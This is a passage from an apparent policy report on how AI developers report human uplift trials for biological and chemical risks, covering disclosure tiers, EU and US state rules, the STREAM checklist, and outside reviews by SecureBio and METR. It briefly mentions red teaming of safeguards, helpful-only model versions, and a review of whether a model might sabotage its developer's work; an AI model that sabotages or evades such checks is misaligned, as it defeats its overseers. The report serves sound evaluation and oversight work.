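Average scores are the most debatable of the harmless items, because attackers can infer from a large gap between the groups that the model works. But companies usually reveal this anyway, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Publishing the internet-only group's average as well would help readers judge the trial, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from it.

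OpenAI drew the line in roughly this place in its GPT-4 study, publishing the scores but not the full rubric.

A company can publish safe versions of some dangerous items. It can say how its rubric divides the points, or how often the model refused requests, without publishing the rubric or the conversations. It can also write a harmless practice task and publish both the task and its complete rubric, so that readers can see how the graders work.

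Once a company stops using a task, it no longer matters whether future models have seen it, so the training-data argument for withholding it no longer applies. The only remaining reasons for secrecy are the hazard and any contracts. For a task about ordinary laboratory skills, the hazard may be small.

### Omissions that hazard doesn't explain

Ho and Berg accepted that developers face difficult tradeoffs, but thought that avoiding information hazards was "unlikely to be the full story." They found that companies often left out the range of possible scores, how they had tried to bring out a model's abilities, whether those efforts were sufficient, and who had done the red teaming. For example, in its card for the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI described red teaming of its biological safeguards but didn't say whether the red teamers were experts.

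Their comparison of system cards over time supports the argument. Anthropic wrote several paragraphs about biology tests for Claude 3 and more than ten pages for Claude 4, about 15 months later. OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than its earlier ones for o1 and o3-mini. Both companies were testing increasingly capable models for much the same danger, so their reports should have changed in the same direction if hazard had been the main reason for withholding details. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference suggests that a company's own habits and priorities have a good deal of influence on how much it discloses.

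Ho and Berg reasoned from what was missing and cited no evidence from inside the companies about why it was missing, so none of this shows that a company hid a bad result.

Ho and Berg also asked whom these tests are for. If a trial only informs the company's own decision, outsiders don't need to see much. If it is meant to persuade the public that a model is safe, outsiders need enough detail to check it. A government that has to act on the result may also need the dangerous details, which is a reason to give different readers different versions.

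### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum proposed a system of this kind in March 2025. Its members, which fund it, are AI developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum based the proposal on discussions with experts and described it as preliminary thinking among its members.

The public tier includes the research question, the general field of biology, the type of test, the models tested, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. For a study with human participants, it also includes their expertise in biology and experience with the AI model. The Forum also recommends publishing example tasks, with anything hazardous removed.

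Developers would share a second tier of more sensitive material only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important suppliers. This tier covers complete threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results and the techniques used to enhance a model. The private tier covers training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model. Only those who need this material to manage the risk would see it, mainly the developer and, where appropriate, a government agency.

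The Forum singled out uplift studies as a case where detailed methods should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. A developer could therefore cite the tiers as a reason to withhold its full protocol and rubric.

These reasons could not justify many of the gaps in published trials. The Forum wrote that studies with human participants should report "the human baseline or participant performance," because readers need it to interpret the results and publishing it probably wouldn't increase the risk. This most naturally includes the control group's average, although the word "or" could allow a developer to report only the assisted group's. Anthropic, a Forum member, later left the control average out of its text on the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview virology trials. The Forum also put a study's statistical power in the public tier, along with enough about the analysis for readers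 to assess the results critically. That seems to require naming the statistical test and explaining any ± figure.

Elicitation was more controversial. Many experts wanted developers to disclose their techniques publicly, but the Forum did not find enough agreement and put these details in the second tier. It suggested that a developer might still publish how many hours it spent or its general approach, which would at least let readers tell a serious effort from a token one.

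The developer decides which tier a detail belongs in. The Forum proposed no outside panel to check the decision and no way to challenge it. It called its recommendations "general rather than absolute," and for several public items, including the main findings, it allowed the tier to depend on the result. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has shared second-tier details with anyone.

Letting a study's result determine how much a company discloses makes some sense. Some experts told the Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the details are then less likely to help anyone cause harm and the claim needs outside review. When a model has crossed a threshold, a company might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

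But a rubric describes the biology, so it is equally hazardous whether the trial's result is reassuring or alarming. And if companies publish details only when the news is good, readers, including attackers, will learn to treat a short report as bad news. Anthropic's account of the two Mythos 5 trials was short, even though the company concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. By the experts' reasoning, that conclusion called for more detail than usual.

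### The EU's Code of Practice

EU rules entitle a regulator to see far more than the public does. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance with the Act another way. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft as signatories (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

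According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's rules apply to new general-purpose models from August 2, 2025, and enforcement begins on August 2, 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before August 2, 2025, and Opus 4.5 after that date.

The Code doesn't require companies to run human trials, but it lists human uplift studies among its examples of suitable tests, along with question sets and red teaming. A company that runs a trial bearing on a serious risk must describe it in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must include all relevant results, the tasks, how the company ran and scored the test, and how it elicited the model's abilities.

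The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the Office asks. Samwald and colleagues seem to have had automated tests in mind, because they don't say what counts as a sample in a trial with human participants. The obvious sample would be a participant's conversation with the model. In the Mythos Preview virology trial, five conversations could cover almost half of the 12 people who had access to the model. The company couldn't choose flattering ones, because the selection is random.

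A company may redact its report to the Office only where national security law requires it, so information hazard is not an accepted reason for withholding any of this. The Office must protect confidential information. It should normally receive the report by the time the model goes on sale, but it can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company first sends an interim version. Officials might then not see the full account of a trial until after customers have the model.

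The Code comes close to covering the protocol and the data, though it names neither. A company must keep a detailed description of its tests for at least ten years after the model goes on sale, in case the Office requests it. The company must also make its tests reproducible. It can show this by giving the Office the test data and methods securely, but it can rely on peer review or a successful outside reproduction instead. The Office therefore won't necessarily receive every participant's scores, although an official could ask what a ± figure meant.

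The public gets much less. Companies have to publish a summary of the report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary only has to describe the results at a high level, so a company could probably comply without publishing any scores from a human trial.

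The Code also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators, unless the company searches and can't find any. A company can skip both these tests and the public summary for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.

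### California, New York and Illinois

US state laws focus more on what companies publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card.

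The law doesn't define "summary" or mention sample sizes, control groups, protocols or data, so even Anthropic's few sentences on the results of the Mythos 5 trials would probably satisfy it. The law encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice, but doesn't require it.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the law covers. It includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a language model, which makes a comparison with an internet-only group relevant. It also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Studies of people hacking with a chatbot's help therefore seem to fall outside the definition, as do studies of manipulation, though the EU's Code covers both.

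California also regulates redactions. A company may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This would help readers of human trials if companies used it, but the rule applies only to information redacted from a published document. A company that leaves the control group's average out of its system card from the start arguably doesn't have to explain the omission.

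The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could matter more. A company that published its one reassuring trial and withheld two alarming ones might violate the ban, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Outsiders would seldom have the data to notice a violation, but employees might. The law protects certain employees who report a suspected violation to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, even if their contracts forbid it.

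The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical rules on summaries, redactions and misleading statements. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for developers.

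New York's main addition is a state office that can consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could in principle require every company to publish group sizes and average scores without the legislature passing another law.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
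| What the public must get | A high-level summary, where necessary | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same as in California |
| What the authorities must get | A full report on tests, results and scoring | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | The same as in California |
| Protocol | Described in the report, with more detail on request | Not covered | Not covered, unless the state office adds it |
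| Data | Random samples, and more on request | Not covered | Not covered, unless the state office adds it |

California and New York keep the summaries they receive about internal use confidential and exempt them from public-records requests. The summaries are a poor source of information on most human trials, because those trials concern what customers or attackers might do with a model.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that makes it the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors must receive everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted audit report (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial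 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). An auditor could therefore see a trial's rubric and data, but the audit covers compliance with the law and with the company's own safety policy, which a company can follow while still running a weak trial.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). All three states let companies meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. In New York this option covers safety incident reports, so companies there would still have to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

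### What government institutes see

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test companies' models under voluntary agreements, but access to a model doesn't show them how the company ran a human trial. To learn that, officials would need the protocol, the rubric and the participants' scores, which a company can decline to share because the agreements are voluntary.

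Some government experts were among the graders for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 creative biology trial, so they have read reports that the public can't see. They would not have learned from grading those reports how Anthropic recruited the participants or whether the control group had used AI.

The AI Security Institute describes independent testing as a way to verify what companies claim about their models' abilities and safety, but it considers the science not yet mature enough for such tests to certify that a model is safe.

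The institutes had published very little by June 2025. Ho and Berg found public evaluations of only two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They also found a UK evaluation from May 2024 that covered five models, but the institute withheld the models' names, so readers could not use the results to check any particular company's claims.

An institute could help without publishing anything hazardous or revealing the rubric. Besides checking that a threshold had not changed, it could examine a company's records and confirm in a few sentences that the published averages matched the scores and that the company had reported every trial it ran.

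## Reporting standards and how developers' reports score against them

With a shared checklist, readers can judge every company's report by the same details, and a hurried safety team can see what to include. The main checklist for tests of dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. Its eight authors include researchers at the testing organization METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and Stanford University. They consulted 23 experts, including some in government and at AI companies.

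### STREAM's criteria and scoring

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. McCaslin and colleagues wrote them for question-and-answer tests, but most have an obvious counterpart in a human trial.

| Category | Criteria | What a report should give | Counterpart in an uplift study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger being tested, the scores that would matter, an example question | Why the task stands in for the threat |
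| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, who graded and how far they agreed | Rubric and graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | The same, plus participants' skill with AI |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions | The assisted group's average and spread |
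| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores for comparison, or a reason for having none | The control group's average and spread |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | The threshold and the decision |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 can apply to any one test.

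Each criterion has a minimum level and a full-credit level. For human graders, the minimum is their qualifications and institution, and the full-credit level adds how many there were and how the company recruited them. A report scores 1 point on a criterion if it gives everything in the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it gives only the minimum, and 0 otherwise.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, so a report that gets a half point on any criterion fails, whatever its total. They still award half points to recognize companies that make an honest but incomplete effort.

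A report is scored only on the information it contains. Anthropic gave the group sizes for its Opus 4.5 virology trial five months after the original report, in another model's system card, so the original would get no credit for them. A company can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report.

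### Guidance for uplift studies

Version 1 of STREAM does not score human uplift studies. It covers them only in Appendix B, which gives provisional advice. The appendix recommends that a report describe:

- how the researchers chose and designed the task, why they measured it as they did, and whether subject experts helped
- the kind of person the study was meant to represent, including what "novice" meant in practice
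- how the researchers recruited participants, with their ages, education and experience in biology or chemistry
- what a study of that size could and could not show
- steps to stop participants from breaking the rules, and any notable cases in which they did
- participants' experience with AI, any training they received, and the models, safeguards and tools they used

Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 trial does fairly well on this list, but it doesn't mention monitoring of the control group or what such a small trial could detect.

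Surprisingly, the list in STREAM's appendix doesn't include the control group's average score. A company could follow the whole list and still omit the number that readers of the Mythos Preview trial most need. STREAM's main criteria do include human scores and their uncertainty, so the appendix works only as an addition to those criteria.

No later version of STREAM for uplift studies seems to have appeared by mid-2026. In May, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* still described STREAM as excluding them. The AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international group of government AI institutes, also lists human uplift studies as a separate type of evaluation.

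### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, applied it two months after its publication in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written to its criteria. The comparison leaves out uplift studies, including the Opus 4 trial.

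For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately, and then all three met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first grading of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The researchers sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing.

OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 STREAM criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. By STREAM's rule, none of the three reports allowed independent scrutiny.

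Reed and colleagues also recorded the best score on each criterion from any test in any report. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met in at least one report, another eight were only partly met in any report, and the remaining seven were not met even partly. A company that copied the best practice from all three reports would have improved a good deal on its own report but still fallen far short of the standard.

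The most notable omissions were example questions, full elicitation details, and a statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't say how they would combine into a higher risk level. The other gaps varied by company. Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labeled confidence intervals.

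Two of these omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. The improvement showed only on the harder version that the test's designers later recommended, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

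The comparison covers three reports from one spring. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating the comparison on newer models.

### What medicine and economics offer

Medical researchers have had reporting standards for decades. CONSORT is a checklist for the report that researchers write after a randomized trial, and SPIRIT is a checklist for the protocol they write before it. A reader who has both the protocol and the report can see whether the researchers did what they had planned.

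Registries make it harder for researchers to quietly change a study's plan. Medical researchers can register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, and economists can use the American Economic Association's registry. Entries are dated, so they show whether the researchers chose their main outcome before they saw the data. They also show that a trial existed, even if nobody published the result. Readers of system cards have no such record to check for either purpose.

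Much of this carries over to AI, but some of it depends on a treatment that stays the same.

| Item | In an uplift study |
|---|---|
| Numbers who enrolled, dropped out and finished | Carries over unchanged |
| Method of random assignment | Carries over unchanged |
| One main outcome, named in advance | Carries over unchanged |
| Graders who don't know who had the treatment | Carries over, though a chatbot's style may give it away |
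| Participants who don't know if they had the treatment | Seldom possible |
| Description of the treatment | Needs the exact model version, prompts, tools and safeguards |
| Public protocol | Needs a restricted version for hazardous tasks |
| A result that stays useful for years | Applies to one model, and needs checking against its successor |

Extensions of both checklists cover AI used in medicine. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on topics such as software versions and how people interact with the system. Under SPIRIT-AI, researchers should plan for updates. But both extensions are designed for clinical outcomes, established regulators and a product that doesn't change much.

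An AI developer may have a new model ready within weeks, before anyone could design and register a new study. The company could instead register a standing protocol once, covering its task, rubric, analysis and threshold, and add a short entry for each model. Anthropic used its virology task for several models in a row, so this would have taken little extra work after the first trial. With a dated amendment, readers would have known when and why it changed its criterion for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8.

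A company can also register a plan that contains hazardous details without revealing the biology. It publishes a hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the text. Any change to the text changes the code, so an institute that later receives the plan can compute the code again and confirm that the company hasn't altered the plan.

### Proposals from 2026

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine public studies of people using AI for harmful tasks, eight of them by developers. It found sample sizes for five studies and available data for one, OpenAI's GPT-4 study. Its assessment of Anthropic was slightly too harsh, because it listed the Opus 4 trial's sample size as missing when the company had given a range.

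Under one proposal, system cards would report three scores: people alone, people with the model, and the model alone. The third is easy to add, and it shows whether participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. Anthropic already did this in the Mythos Preview trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want companies to stop treating a nonsignificant result as reassurance. They recommend an equivalence test, in which the company names the largest uplift it would accept and claims safety only if the data rule out anything larger. Claude Opus 4 would have failed this test at Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8, because the plausible range for its uplift ratio extended well above that.

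Their advice on sample size can permit trials that are too small. They ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give as an example a ratio of 5 between the average scores of people with and without the model. Suppose the control group averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 12 points in both groups. A ratio of 5 would then mean an average of 50% with the model, and four people in each group would be enough to detect that difference. A trial of that size would meet the standard but could easily miss a doubling of people's scores.

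*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for any randomized trial of AI assistance. Its most useful tool for a reader is a template for stating a result. A sound claim should include the population, the task, the model, the alternative it was compared with, the time period, and how much access to the model changed the outcome, with a confidence interval.

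The Mythos Preview virology trial only partly fits the template because Anthropic's text gives neither the size of the change nor a confidence interval. Readers also don't know how the company assigned people to groups, so they can't be sure that the model caused the change.

The guidelines also rank studies by how much outsiders can check. At the first level, researchers say whether they took steps such as preregistering the study. At the second, they share the documents and data, and at the third, an independent party confirms that what they shared is complete. The fourth level covers repeating the analysis or the study itself. Anthropic's statement that it "pre-registered" its criteria for the Opus 4.5 trial reaches only the first level.

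*Principles and Guidelines* proposes the 0.5% cutoff to stop false alarms from setting a precedent. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, and want companies to publish results both with and without strict corrections. Their argument is stronger for decisions about releasing a model, because the 0.5% cutoff makes it easier for a company to dismiss a worrying result as unproven. With 25 people in each group, it raises the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect from about 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations.

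### Amazon's published framework

In July 2026, Amazon showed how much a developer can publish about an uplift study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 participants without specialist training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

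The framework requires a company to decide in advance who counts as a nonexpert, which threats and stages of an attack the study covers, and how large an improvement counts. For each type of weapon, one group planned without the model and revised its plans with the model on a second day. Another group never had the model, and a third had it from the start. Each plan's score was based on ratings from at least four experts, who didn't know which participants had used the model.

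Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model significantly improved the same score, by at least 10% of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Gupta and colleagues report that developers then changed the model's training and filters, and that results from a repeat test fell below the thresholds.

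Because the design is public, outsiders can see its weaknesses. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra day of work, which would exaggerate uplift. Requiring both kinds of improvement biases the result toward understating uplift, because an attacker needs the model to help in only one way. The 10% rule can also miss a large relative gain. Experts rated each plan's chance of success from 0% to 100%, and a model that raised it from 1% to 10% would fall short on that measure despite multiplying the chance by ten.

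The account also has smaller gaps. Its main text says the researchers balanced the groups by experience with language models, but doesn't say whether they assigned people at random. The published group sizes add up to 531, not 527. Gupta and colleagues don't name the model, so customers can't tell which product the result concerns.

### Advice from Canada

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is less detailed but applies to every kind of test. It asks evaluators to state, at minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts would be useful in uplift studies, where a consulting firm may write the rubric and grade the plans while hoping for more work from the developer.

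The advice, like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, separates what the public should see from what governments and other trusted bodies can see. ISED adds that a company withholding its test material should still explain how it made and checked that material, perhaps with invented examples.

### A trial summary, rewritten

An invented example shows how much a short summary can hide. Suppose a company's system card contains only this:

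> Participants with the model wrote significantly better plans than participants with only the internet. The uplift was below the company's threshold.

A version that follows Appendix B and STREAM's main criteria might read:

> The task stood in for the planning stage of a biological threat. Three outside microbiologists helped choose a harmless laboratory procedure that calls for similar planning. The trial did not test practical skill. Participants were undergraduates aged 19 to 24 who had passed at least one biology course and never worked in a laboratory. The company advertised at four universities and paid $40 an hour, with a bonus for high scores. A computer randomly assigned 62 people to two groups, and 30 in each group finished. Both groups had 12 hours over two days and took the same one-hour lesson on chatbots, which contained no biology. About three-quarters of each group already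 used a chatbot every week. The assisted group had a helpful-only version of the model, fixed for the whole trial, with web search. The control group's laptops blocked AI sites, but two people got around the block. The main result includes them, and excluding them would make the difference one point larger. Two microbiologists scored every plan without knowing who had the model, and their scores had a correlation of 0.8. The average score was 48% with the model and 30% without it (standard deviations 18 and 16 points), a difference of 18 points with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 27. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 points. The company had set its threshold at 25 points, so the trial cannot rule out uplift above that level. A government institute received the task, rubric and threshold before the trial and confirms that this summary matches them.

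The short version sounds reassuring, but the long version shows that the true uplift could be above the threshold. The long version doesn't name an organism, a laboratory step or a mistake to avoid, and it would fit on one page of a system card.

### Cost

Anyone who has run a trial properly already has nearly all the facts needed for the longer summary and can report them in hours. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences.

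Meeting the 2026 proposals for how to run a trial costs much more. The table shows how many people a trial needs in each group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

| Standard | Cutoff | Chance of detecting the difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 5% | 80% | 63 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 5% | 95% | 104 |
| *Principles and Guidelines* | 0.5% | 80% (assumed) | 107 |
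| Both combined | 0.5% | 95% | 159 |

*Principles and Guidelines* advises planning for an even smaller difference, of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, when nobody knows how large a difference to expect. At 0.4, a trial with two groups needs about 334 people. Paying each of them for 16 hours at $200 an hour, the rate in one of STREAM's invented examples, would cost about $1.1 million. A large developer can afford that, but it may not find 334 suitable biologists before its next release.

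Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running large trials occasionally and using benchmark scores to predict the uplift of models released in between. The idea is sensible, but it needs results from many comparable trials. The nine studies in their review used different tasks and scoring methods, and several didn't report an uplift ratio.

A company could also adopt only some of the recommendations. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against this in trial design, because a large sample can't make up for a control group that secretly used AI. The warning applies less to reporting, where each additional detail helps the reader even if others are missing. *Principles and Guidelines* also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

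### Box-ticking

A company could satisfy a checklist with empty sentences. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. They also had five people score two reports using a draft of the checklist, to see whether the scorers agreed. Some criteria are still easy to satisfy. For example, a report gets half a point for saying that its graders largely agreed, even if it gives no figure. ISED warns that rigid standards can encourage gaming.

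Adding up points would make the problem worse, because it treats every criterion as equally important. In an uplift study, the control group's average is far more useful than the number of days the safety team had to discuss the results, but each would be worth one point. Readers learn more from a list of what is missing than from a total, and a list gives a company less reason to collect easy points.

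### Criticism of companies that publish

Scoring can also make companies that publish more look worse than those that publish less. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and noted that some other companies had published no report on their main models or too little to compare. The results therefore show the gaps in these three companies' reports but omit the other companies. Including the missing companies, with a zero for every criterion, would correct the impression that the three were the worst.

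The same problem arises within a company, because STREAM grades each test separately. A developer that describes a weak trial in two paragraphs adds a column of low scores to its results, which it could avoid by leaving the trial out. Graders can reduce the incentive to omit trials by requiring each report to list every test the company ran, including those it doesn't describe.

### Good reports of poor studies

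STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report could meet the whole standard even if its tests were badly flawed, and that nobody should use a score to judge whether a model is safe. A company might still advertise a high score as if it were a safety rating.

A poor study is still useful if it is reported well. Meta's researchers disclosed the main flaw in their hacking study, so readers know that practice may explain the novices' gain and can give that result less weight.

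## Outside assessors and what they are allowed to check

Even a report that meets every item on a checklist is still the company's own account of its trial. Companies often answer doubts about such accounts by naming the outside organizations they worked with, but those organizations do four quite different jobs:

- A supplier carries out part of the company's trial, such as recruiting participants or grading their work.
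- A tester gets access to the model and runs its own tests on it.
- A reviewer reads the company's methods and reasoning and judges whether the conclusion follows.
- An auditor checks what the company published against the trial's records, including the protocol, the usage logs and each participant's scores.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims, make methods more independent and supplement a company's expertise. A supplier mainly adds expertise. It takes an auditor to confirm that a trial happened as described, and nobody seems to have published an audit of a developer's private human trial.

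OpenAI released the raw data from its GPT-4 study, so anyone can check the statistics. But the scores can't show whether someone in the control group used a chatbot.

### Contractors inside the trial

Deloitte has the largest role of any outsider Anthropic names in its trials. It graded the plans in the Opus 4 trial, designed the rubric for two later virology trials and did red teaming for Anthropic. SepalAI and Mercor supplied participants.

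Deloitte could probably say how closely its graders agreed, whether they knew who had used Claude, and why the Opus 4.5 group's average score later changed. But the public seems to have only Anthropic's account of Deloitte's work. Outside grading makes it harder for a company to adjust scores itself. It doesn't protect against a control group that cheated or a trial that the company left out, because graders see the finished plans, not the sessions in which people wrote them.

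Deloitte would be a poor choice to audit these trials, since it would be checking its own rubric and grades.

### SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests, but the model kept its trained refusals. SecureBio ran its own question sets and computer-based biology tasks, and three staff members with PhDs spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model.

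GPT-5.5 outperformed human experts on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. On a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. SecureBio's staff thought the model's caution probably limited how much it would help novices, but it might still help experienced people. They did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals.

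OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a limited group in June 2026. This time SecureBio also received a helpful-only version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a biosecurity task that the version meant for launch refused outright and on which the helpful-only version set a new record. SecureBio would have learned nothing about the model's ability on that task if it had tested only the launch version.

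OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose the methods and published its own findings, some of which were unflattering. In a test of its safeguards after the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%.

Neither assessment was a human uplift study, because SecureBio did not measure how people performed with the model's help. It could only compare experts working alone with the model working alone on the same questions. That comparison was uneven, because many experts answered only some of the questions. The only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 on the test of the rarest knowledge had answered two questions.

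SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on some tasks, but it based this on its own staff's judgment after using the model. It had no control group, and neither did the Mythos 5 teams that reported moderate to high uplift.

A tester could run a small human trial in an access window as short as the one for GPT-5.5. Participants in the Mythos Preview virology trial worked for only three days. Recruiting participants and grading their protocols would take much longer, but neither requires access to the model. Persuading the company to wait for the grades before releasing the model would be harder.

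With early access, assessors may also test a different model from the one customers get. The GPT-5.5 version that SecureBio tested in April scored 53% on the test of rare knowledge. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The released GPT-5.5 may have been stronger than the early version, or SecureBio may have run the test differently the second time.

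Anthropic has not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological risks for Claude Mythos 5.1, although it gave outside groups a similar version to examine for other risks, such as the model acting autonomously.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a review published in October 2025, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, got more evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another unredacted report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

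A review published that May came closest to checking human data. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes what the reviewers found when they saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Five of the 16 employees had not initially answered "unlikely," and Anthropic had followed up with all five. One of them never directly answered the question, which METR (2026) summarized as Anthropic counting a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report.

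The survey itself also had problems that readers of the published result could not have known about. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%," so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% gave the same answer. In the opening line, the company told employees that it would use the survey to help rule a dangerous level of ability in or out, and the main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see."

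METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

The review still fell well short of an audit. METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Anthropic allowed it and redacted nothing. METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in that area.

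METR's review also took about two months, from March 6 to its publication on May 8. A month before it came out, Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

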